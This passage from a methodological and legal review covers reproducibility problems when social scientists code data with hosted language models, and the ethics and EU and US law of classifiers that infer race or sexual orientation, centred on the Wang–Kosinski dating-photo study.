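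Recoding with another language model is a harder test, but it can also miss errors. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera used tweets by members of the American Congress that people had coded for incivility. According to the human labels, Republicans' tweets were uncivil less often than Democrats'. Ten combinations of language model and prompt all gave the opposite result, and eight of the estimates were statistically significant. A researcher who had checked one combination against the other nine would have thought the finding was solid.

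RoBERTa, a smaller model, closely matched the human estimate, but this is weak evidence that the coders were right because the pair had fine-tuned it on the coders' labels. New coders who read the tweets without knowing who wrote them would be a better check on both the original coders and the models, though people can share a bias, as Cook's raters did. A recoding is most useful when the new instrument is likely to make different mistakes from the original.

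### What can stop a rerun

Researchers who use a company's model over the internet have no copy of it, and the company can withdraw it. OpenAI will shut down the original GPT-5, with its mini and nano versions, on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after their release. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 follow on 14 January 2027. These shutdowns will remove three of the four models that Ludwig and colleagues tested on congressional bills. Versions that researchers have fine-tuned on their own examples disappear with the underlying model. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o, and peer review can easily take longer than that.

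The company recommends a replacement for each model, but rerunning a study on the replacement means recoding the data, and the labels can change substantially. In the experiment by Reiter and colleagues, GPT-4o mini applied the hate speech label to about twice as many tweets as GPT-5.4, which is from the same company.

A model can also change while keeping its name. Törnberg warns that ChatGPT has changed without notice and advises researchers to use a fixed version, with a date in its name, instead of the website. OpenAI promises not to make changes that affect the output of such versions, but *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes a possible exception. Its experiment measured how far AI agents' preferences follow the model that grades them, which is not a coding task. In May 2026, eight runs with the August 2024 version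 of GPT-4o gave an average effect of 1.18. In June, eight runs with the same version and procedure all gave exactly zero. The paper attributes this to a silent update. That may be right, but a fault elsewhere, such as a program that no longer read the replies correctly, could also produce eight results of exactly zero.

Barrie, Palmer and Spirling, as summarised by Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, repeated the same labelling tasks over several months. Labels from hosted models varied more than those from crowd workers, and the variation affected both estimates and statistical significance. Labels from a Llama model run on the researchers' own machine varied less than the workers' labels. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that the team tested several models but only one pool of workers, so the comparison probably understates how much human coding varies.

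Many reruns fail for more ordinary reasons. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) examined 85 software-engineering papers that used language models. Fifty had shared no code or data, or too little to use. The team tried to rerun 18 studies that used OpenAI's models and seemed to have complete materials, but only five would run. It could not fully reproduce any of the five, although most of the results held up in two.

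In one of the five, the original researchers had reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9 percent of Python programs correctly, but the reruns gave 46 to 55 percent. They had not stated which version of GPT-4 they used, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one. Nobody can tell whether the model changed or the two teams used different versions. Withdrawn models affected at least four of the 18 studies, and missing files affected six.

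Randomness is a smaller problem. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and a program picks one. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks a less likely word. At zero, it should always pick the most likely word, but Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues point out in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* that hardware differences can still change the output. Some models, including GPT-5, do not let users set the temperature.

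In three runs of one task, the open model Gemma 4 had F1 scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144, so it was consistent but not accurate. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera suggest counting a rerun as successful if its score falls within a range fixed in advance, such as two standard deviations either side of the original average, which here would be about 0.511 to 0.515. They recommend similar ranges for regression estimates, since a few changed labels can move an estimate while the F1 score stays the same.

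Researchers often cannot share the items they coded. Publishers hold the copyright in news articles and children's books, photographs can identify people, and users delete posts. Researchers can still publish each item's identifier and label, along with the model's raw replies where these do not reveal the text. Others can then rerun the statistics even after the model is no longer available, but they cannot recode the items to find mistakes in the labels.

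### Models that researchers can archive

The developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can keep a copy. These models used to be much weaker than commercial ones. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) compares the two on 34 political science coding tasks, including stance, tone and topic. The open models often performed nearly as well, especially on simple tasks, but results varied enough between tasks that researchers still need to test a model on their own material. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) recommends that researchers who prefer a closed model first run an open one on the same task. If the two do about equally well, there is little reason to depend on a model that the company may withdraw.

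Repeating a study requires the same software and numerical precision, as well as a copy of the model. Precision can differ because researchers often round a model's numbers to make it fit on a smaller computer. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) ran open models on local machines, always took the likeliest word, and fixed both the software and the way items were grouped for processing, which should give identical labels each time. Models that write out their reasoning before answering are harder to control. Online repositories can also change or close, so Timoneda and Vallejo Vera advise depositing a dated copy with a permanent identifier.

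### Fixing the coding procedure in advance

To preregister a study, a researcher deposits a dated plan before seeing the results. For machine coding, the plan should include the codebook, the prompt, the model version, the size of the human-coded sample and how she will draw it, the lowest agreement she will accept, and how she will handle items the model refuses to code. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) includes a template. The researcher refines the prompt on a small development sample, then registers the final version and runs it on the whole collection.

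A hosted model could still change between registration and the last batch of texts. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* therefore recommends an audit set, a representative sample that the researcher fixes at the start and describes in the preregistration. The model codes this sample again at intervals. In the paper's worked example, the model's kappa with the human labels is 0.61 in August and 0.58 after an update in October, which is close enough to continue. In November it falls to 0.53 after a change in numerical precision, and the researcher adjusts the settings. The researcher should also compare the share of items in each category, because a new version might match the coders just as often but make its mistakes in the opposite direction, and kappa alone could miss this.

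Preregistration protects less in a machine-coded study than in a laboratory experiment, where the data do not exist yet. A researcher who already has the texts could try many prompts on them before registering the one that supports her hypothesis. The plan is more convincing if she registers it before she can obtain the outcome, for example before an election whose result she wants to explain.

### A disclosure list

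*GUIDE-LLM*, a checklist that Feuerriegel and colleagues published in 2026, is the closest thing to an agreed list of disclosures for the behavioural and social sciences. They asked 68 experts to rate possible items, revised the list, and then had 80 experts vote on each item. The checklist consists of the 14 items that more than two thirds supported, and several others are optional. The table lists the information a reader needs to judge a machine-coded study and shows whether the checklist asks for it.

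| What to disclose | Why a reader needs it | In *GUIDE-LLM*? |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact model version and date of use** | "ChatGPT" has been the name of many models, which give different labels | Yes |
| **Full prompt and codebook** | Small changes in wording alter the labels, and nobody can recode the items without the definitions | Prompt yes, codebook only in part |
| **Settings, such as temperature and number of runs** | Others need them for a rerun and to judge how much the labels vary | Yes |
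| **Rules for turning replies into labels** | A search for the word "hostile" also finds "not hostile" | Yes |
| **Refused and discarded items, by group** | Dropping more items from one group can create a false difference | Yes, but not by group |
| **Every model and prompt tried** | The published result could be the first attempt or the fiftieth | In part |
| **Human-coded sample, with how the researcher chose it, who coded it and how well they agreed** | Corrections need a random sample, and labels depend on the coders | Yes |
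| **Error rates for each group compared** | Uneven error can create, hide or reverse a finding | Optional |

Researchers often leave out even the basic items. Eight of the 85 papers that Angermeir and colleagues studied did not name the model. When Nakamura and colleagues recoded texts from 14 published studies, they had to reconstruct most of the codebooks from the articles, with help from a language model, and could not know whether their versions matched what the original coders had read. *TaMPERing with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that unless researchers report their parsing rules, readers cannot see how often the model failed to follow its instructions.

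Researchers disagree about whether to report every configuration they tried. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera think it unrealistic to expect researchers to list every prompt, and ask for a summary of what was changed and how the output changed. Argyle and colleagues want an appendix describing earlier prompts and other models tested, and urge editors to reward researchers who report failed attempts. Keeping a full record need not take much work, since the program that sends the requests can automatically save each prompt, its date and the resulting labels. Researchers could still dishonestly delete entries, but they would no longer have to rely on memory to report what they tried.

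Making group error rates optional is harder to defend for measurement studies. At least a third of the panel must have declined to require any discussion of bias between groups. This may be because the checklist also covers uses such as writing survey questions or running a chatbot, which have no error rates to report. For a study that compares groups, group error rates matter more than most of the 14 required items.

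Researchers can also complete the checklist without meeting a high standard, because they may answer "no" to both the question of whether people validated the model's output and the question of whether the code is public. Feuerriegel and colleagues say they want to promote transparency, not dictate how researchers use models.

### What journals and other checklists require

Other fields have their own checklists, which matter most when journals require them. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) separates what researchers must report from what they should report, which makes it harder to leave an item unanswered. Health researchers have TRIPOD-LLM, with 19 main items and 50 sub-items, and the REFORMS checklist for machine learning in science has 32 items. *ELEVATE-GenAI* (2025), a set of guidelines for health economics, compares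 these and others. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, writing for political scientists, also ask for hardware details and copies of any models the researcher has trained.

The strictest journal rules mainly concern rerunning a study's analysis. Political Analysis (2025) requires authors to make their data and code public once a paper is conditionally accepted, and its own team reproduces the results before final acceptance. Authors who cannot share their data must say so when they submit. Such checks seem to work. Xu and Yang (2026) used an AI-assisted procedure to rerun 384 studies, containing 3,382 statistical models, from three leading political science journals. They found that rules requiring journals to verify results, combined with rules requiring authors to archive data, made studies reproducible.

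Badges that conferences award for shared materials are less reliable. Angermeir and colleagues examined a group of software studies about a year after Association for Computing Machinery conferences had certified their materials as reusable, and found that half did not meet the standard and may never have met it. The American Political Science Association also has general standards for access to data, but Timoneda and Vallejo Vera regard existing rules as a minimum that has left gaps in reporting, especially in studies that use language models.

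If researchers deposit only the file of labels used in a machine-coded study, a journal can rerun the regressions and reproduce the published results even if the labels are wrong. If they also deposit the human-coded sample, with the model's label beside each coder's and the group each item belongs to, the journal can recalculate the error rates for each group in a few minutes, even if copyright or privacy keeps the items themselves out of the file.

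## Consent, imposed categories and the law

Other researchers can check a study if its data file lists the model's label beside each coder's. When the items are people, the file also records the race, gender or personality that the model assigned to each person, and hardly any of them agreed to that. The best-known dispute over this practice concerned a trait that many people have good reason to keep private.

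### The dating-site study

In 2017 Wang and Kosinski, of Stanford University, reported that a computer could tell gay people from straight people by their faces. Their article appeared in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* the next year. They took 35,326 pictures from public profiles on an American dating website, all of white users who described themselves as gay or straight. A neural network built to recognise the same person in different pictures converted each face into a list of numbers, and a regression learned to predict orientation from those numbers.

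Given one picture of a gay man and one of a straight man, the classifier picked out the gay man 81 percent of the time. The equivalent figure for women was 71 percent. With five pictures of each person, accuracy rose to 91 percent for men and 83 percent for women. Human judges were right 61 percent of the time for men and 54 percent for women.

Kosinski and Wang defend the study in *Author Note*, last updated in 2022, and explain what 91 percent means in practice. If 70 of 1,000 men are gay, the 100 men with the highest scores would include 47 gay men and 53 straight men. Labelling those 100 men gay and the rest straight would be correct for 92.4 percent of the 1,000, slightly less than the 93 percent for calling every man straight. The 91 percent is the chance of correctly ranking a pair of one gay and one straight man, like the "classification success" that Lee and Velez report, but Kosinski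 and Wang treat it in places as the share of people labelled correctly.

Critics doubted that Kosinski and Wang's classifier relied on facial features at all. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* (2018), asked 8,000 Americans about their appearance and habits. In a pair of one lesbian and one straight woman, guessing that a woman who wears eyeshadow is straight identified the lesbian 63 percent of the time. Six more questions, about things such as make-up, hair length, glasses and outdoor work, raised this to 70 percent, about as accurate as the classifier with one photograph. Kosinski and Wang replied that the outline of the face alone gave more than 70 percent accuracy among men and 60 percent among women. But the outline also changes with the camera's angle, and the critics suspected that straight men more often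 photograph themselves from slightly below, which makes the jaw look bigger.

New data supported both sides. Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, used about 20,000 dating pictures from many countries and found broadly similar accuracy. Even with pictures blurred to a grid of 25 coloured squares, accuracy was 63 percent for men and 72 percent for women. Dawei Wang, in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), covered the faces and found that a thin border of background was enough to beat chance. Such classifiers therefore use at least some information from outside the face.

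If the clues lie in how people present themselves, a classifier can expose people who post their own pictures but will probably do worse on someone filmed by a street camera. In an older experiment that the critics cite, people identified gay men with 58 percent accuracy from pictures the men had posted themselves and 52 percent from pictures their friends had posted. Kosinski and Wang argue that grooming and style can still expose people, because people make many of these choices without thinking. That is a good answer for anyone with an online profile, and the critics agree that the privacy concern remains.

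In *Gayface Data Replicability Problems* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman published an anonymous reanalysis of the posted files that raised doubts about the original data. Wang and Kosinski had reported 3,947 gay men after balancing their sample by age and number of pictures. The critics shuffled the posted data and repeated the balancing five million times without ever getting fewer than 3,994. In a later version of the files, one shuffle reduced the classifier's score to below 57 percent. Gelman had not checked their work, and a score that close to guessing could also mean that the shuffle accidentally separated the faces from their labels. Because two other researchers found the effect in their own data, the reanalysis casts more doubt on the published figures than on whether pictures carry any information about orientation.

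### Consent to an inference

People who posted pictures on a dating site to meet someone did not agree to help build a program that guesses other people's sexual orientation. Their profiles already stated their own orientation, so the classifier revealed little about them. It could instead expose people who have told nobody, and no consent form for the training pictures could have protected them.

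Ethics boards seldom examine this problem, because many treat public material as needing no consent. Stanford's board approved the study and also let the researchers post an anonymised version of the data. Researchers treated public material this way before they used classifiers. *At the Crossroads of Conspicuous and Concealable*, a 2011 study of how people judge sexual orientation, showed 71 raters 300 photographs from public dating profiles. Each rater gave written consent as a participant, but the people in the photographs were treated as research material.

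Researchers have also inferred sexual orientation from sources other than faces. The 2018 review *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* lists seven studies that used online traces. Six of them used social media data such as friendships, Facebook "Likes" and the places where users had checked in.

The best reply is that human coders have always assigned people to categories without asking. Gilens's coders recorded the race of poor people pictured in news magazines, and this seems to have wronged no one. A consent rule would have made his study impossible, since nobody could have traced the people in the pictures. It would also have biased the result if those who agreed differed from those who refused. His results did not label anyone publicly, because he reported only the share of the poor people pictured who were black.

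This reply works well for perceived race, which every reader of the magazines could also see. It is weaker for sexual orientation or personality, which a person may choose not to show. The MBA graduates whose personalities Guenzel's team scored had posted their pictures to find work. The scores were only weakly linked to personality, but the objection still holds because a wrong guess about someone can also do harm. A researcher relying on the precedent of human coding should therefore ask whether her classifier records what an ordinary viewer would notice or infers what the person has chosen not to show.

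Group results can still identify individuals. If a table gives the racial makeup of each city council and the classifier labelled only one member of a council Black, anyone who knows the council can work out who that is. The file of labels is riskier because each row describes one person. To reduce these risks, researchers can replace names with codes, merge small groups in published tables, and give the full file only to people who agree to conditions on its use.

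### Two genders and a handful of races

A classifier has to choose from the categories in its training data. Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020), in *How We’ve Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, examined the documentation of 92 image databases used in research on faces. Thirty-three gave every image a gender label, and 15 of those also gave it a race label.

| | Gender labels | Race labels |
|---|---|---|
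| **Databases that label every image** | 33 | 15 |
| **Explain how they assigned the labels** | 4 | 6 |
| **Also give a source for the categories** | 2 | 3 |

Nearly all the gender labels were some version of "male" and "female". The one exception recorded 5 percent of its faces as "unsure". The databases shared no common scheme for race. One sorted people into "Caucasian" and "Moroccan", and another, PUBFIG, sorted them into White, Asian, Black and Indian. PUBFIG's gender labels were "male" and "attractive woman", with no label for other women. A researcher who downloads a classifier trained on such a database adopts the database's categories, often without any record of why its makers chose them.

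Some people fit no available label. In the survey by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, about 2 percent of respondents identified with both "she" and "he" or with neither. A classifier with only two gender labels would mislabel all such people, however accurate it was otherwise. This hardly affects a study of the ratio of men to women in news pictures. But researchers could not use the same labels to measure how often non-binary people appear in the news, and a reader might wrongly conclude from the results that the pictures included none.

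The Stanford study had a similar gap, because it left out bisexual people. In the same survey, about 6 percent of respondents called themselves homosexual, gay or lesbian, but 10 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women reported some attraction to their own sex. Kosinski and Wang answer that leaving people out does not deny that they exist, and that a classifier can still separate the two groups it was trained on, which defends the accuracy figures. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) make a different criticism in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*. They argue that judging someone's orientation is a social act, based on signals people send and read in particular settings, and that a study that removes the setting to be objective also removes much of what it set out to study.

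The strongest case for fixed categories comes from research on discrimination, because a researcher who refuses to record race cannot find out whether referees or employers favour one race. Even Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, who criticise the Stanford study, accept this argument. They praise a project in which Google's gender classifier helped to show that men were seen and heard nearly twice as often as women in Hollywood films. They object to claims about hidden traits, which the film study did not make.

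This defence requires the researcher to say what the label means. A face classifier records perceived gender, so labelling its output "gender" is misleading. Pew Research Center, which used a two-category classifier to study news images, acknowledges that its tool could not separate a person's appearance from their gender identity. Luo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *A Sociotechnical Lens for Evaluating Computer Vision Models*, recommend checking a model against a varied group of annotators trained to treat gender as fluid. They also warn that a language model asked to code an image from the viewpoint of a non-binary person may not answer, which would leave gaps in the data about the people the researcher was trying to include.

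### A classifier in other hands

A researcher who publishes a classifier cannot control what others do with it. Scheuerman and colleagues point to China, where the government has used facial classification trained to pick out people who look like Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Andrews and colleagues name companies that have turned research methods into products. One product they discuss, Faception, offers defence contractors predictions of "terrorism" and "bingo playing".

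Errors make such uses more dangerous because straight people can be harmed too. In Kosinski and Wang's example of 1,000 men, 53 of the 100 the classifier ranks most likely to be gay are straight. If police in a country that punishes gay sex used it on a million men, with the same proportions, they would suspect 100,000 men, 53,000 of them straight, and miss 23,000 of the 70,000 gay men.

Kosinski and Wang reply that they used free software and standard methods rather than building a new tool, and they cite patents as evidence that companies already knew what faces could reveal. They argue that the people at risk deserved a warning and that warnings work, since Facebook stopped making "Likes" public within weeks of Kosinski's 2013 paper on them. The sociologist Greggor Mattson finds this patronising, because gay artists and organisations, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights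 group, were already working on the danger.

The reply is a fair defence of publishing the finding, but it does not justify releasing a working classifier or the data to train one. Wang and Kosinski removed variables from the posted data, added random noise and wrote in the code that nobody should use the data for new research, but these precautions also made the study harder to check. When the anonymous critics got different numbers, the posted files could no longer be compared directly with the published article. Giving the original files to a few outside researchers, under an agreement that forbids other uses, would have better protected against misuse and made the study easier to check.

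Individuals can do little to protect themselves, because the classifier still worked in Dawei Wang's tests when he blurred or masked the pictures. He concludes that companies and governments should be responsible for protecting people. Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang doubt that even the best privacy laws would stop hackers or foreign agencies, and put more hope in tolerance. The European Union has nevertheless tried to ban some uses of such classifiers.

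### What the EU AI Act forbids

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) bans a short list of practices. Under Article 5(1)(g), in force since February 2025, nobody may sell, put into service or use a system that categorises individual people from their biometric data to infer any of these traits:

- race
- political opinions
- trade union membership
- religious or philosophical beliefs
- sex life or sexual orientation

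Biometric data, which include facial images, are data that a program derives from someone's body or behaviour. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed many parts of the Act in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the regulation withdrew none of the existing bans and added two on other practices.

The list leaves out gender, age, skin tone and personality, so the ban does not cover counting women in news pictures or scoring the personality of MBA graduates. It also does not cover "labelling or filtering" of lawfully acquired biometric datasets. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of labelling pictures to make sure a dataset represents every group. A researcher who adds perceived race to a collection of photographs could argue that she is doing the same, although she wants the labels as research results and not to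 balance a training set.

Article 2(6) of the AI Act exempts AI systems and models, and their output, if they were specifically developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and ..." (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text). A race classifier that a university team trains itself and uses only for a study should qualify.

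Several common practices fit this wording badly. A team that asks a commercial language model to state the race of people in photographs is using a product made for general sale. Under the Act's preamble, such systems remain covered even when researchers use them, so the team would have to rely on the labelling exception. The exemption also ends when the purpose changes, so a university that licensed its race classifier to a recruitment firm would be supplying a banned system. A classifier released online for anyone to use is an uncertain case, because it is hard to call research its sole purpose once other people use it for something else.

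Lawful systems can still carry legal duties. VdA, a Portuguese law firm, notes that since August 2026 users of biometric categorisation systems have had to disclose this, in practice by telling the people whose faces they process. Unless the research exemption applied, a team that counted women with a commercial tool would have to inform everyone in its pictures, which would hardly be feasible with thousands of press photographs. Stricter rules will apply to systems that screen job applicants, including by personality. Amendments have postponed these rules until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

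The amendments also make it easier to find differences in error rates between groups. Article 4a lets companies process sensitive data, such as people's race, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in an AI system. Europe's data-protection authorities had asked in January 2026 to keep the "strictly necessary" test, the National Law Review reported. Article 4a helps the maker of a face classifier measure these differences, but it does not entitle a sociologist to collect data on people's race to study employers.

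### Data protection in Europe

Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the EU's data-protection law in place, so research that falls outside the Act must still comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (2016). Unless an exception applies, Article 9 of that regulation prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, which include data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation.

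Article 9 of the GDPR, which restricts the processing of sensitive data, also covers inferences about sensitive traits. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing the name of an official's spouse or partner fell under Article 9 because it could reveal sexual orientation. In 2023 the court added that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct, so a classifier's incorrect labels get the same protection as its correct ones. Photographs are not automatically sensitive data, but race labels attached to them are.

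A research team is likely to rely on one of three exceptions. The first is explicit consent, which suits a survey but is seldom practical for an archive of pictures. The second covers data that people have clearly made public themselves. It could apply to the sexual orientation a user states on an open dating profile, but would be hard to apply to one that a program infers. In 2024 the Court ruled that a man who had spoken publicly about being gay had not, by doing so, allowed Facebook to process other data about his sexual orientation.

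The research exception is the most useful. It allows processing that is necessary for scientific research if EU or national law provides for it and protects the people concerned, so whether a team can rely on it depends on the country. German law, for example, allows such processing without consent where the researcher's interest considerably outweighs the person's. A team will usually have to assess the risks in writing before it starts, replace names with codes where it can, and keep only the data it needs. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, it may publish a notice about the study instead. The regulation does not protect the dead, so it does not cover a study of census records from 1870.

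A study of whether Black candidates win fewer elections has a good case for this exception, because it needs data on race and can report totals. Inferring the sexual orientation of private people would be much harder to justify, because the danger to them is greater and a researcher could usually ask volunteers instead.

### The position in the United States

The United States has no federal law like the European ban. The main federal rules on research ethics, known as the Common Rule, apply to studies that federal agencies fund or conduct, and many universities apply them to other studies too. They protect living people when a researcher collects data by interacting with them or obtains identifiable private information about them. A public profile is not private information, so a study like the one at Stanford can often go ahead without consent, and a review board may find that it does not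 count as research on human subjects.

Under the rules, a board that does review a study is also not supposed to count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained from it among the risks. The board can consider whether a leaked file would hurt the people in the pictures, but not whether a government might later use the method on other people. That leaves researchers, journals and funders to deal with the reuse objection.

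Some states are stricter. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (2008) requires a private organisation to get written consent before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry. It allows damages of $1,000 for a careless violation and $5,000 for a deliberate one. The law excludes photographs, but courts have let people sue over measurements that software took from photographs. Illinois residents sued IBM in 2020 over Diversity in Faces, a collection the company had built from Flickr pictures to make face recognition fairer. It was one of only two databases in Scheuerman's survey to explain its labels and give sources for its categories for both race and gender, but this documentation did not settle the question of consent. The Illinois law does not cover state universities, and courts have dismissed claims against some private universities, treating them as exempt financial institutions.

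The table applies these rules to some typical projects. It assumes that the team in the United States uses public material and that no state law adds conditions.

| Project | EU AI Act | EU data-protection law | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Race of characters drawn in children's books** | No real people, so no ban | Does not apply | No consent needed |
| **Race of city councillors, with a classifier built for the study** | Exempt as research | Needs a legal exception and safeguards | No consent needed |
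| **Race of city councillors, with a commercial language model** | Banned unless it counts as labelling a dataset | Needs a legal exception and safeguards | No consent needed |
| **Sexual orientation from dating profiles, with a classifier built for the study** | Exempt as research | Hard to justify without explicit consent | Usually no consent needed |
| **Race or sexual orientation of job applicants, for an employer** | Banned | Almost always unlawful | Not research, and anti-discrimination law forbids using it to reject people |

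The same study of councillors can therefore be lawful or unlawful in Europe depending on the software the team chose. In the United States, the Stanford study would probably pass an ethics board as easily today as it did in 2017.
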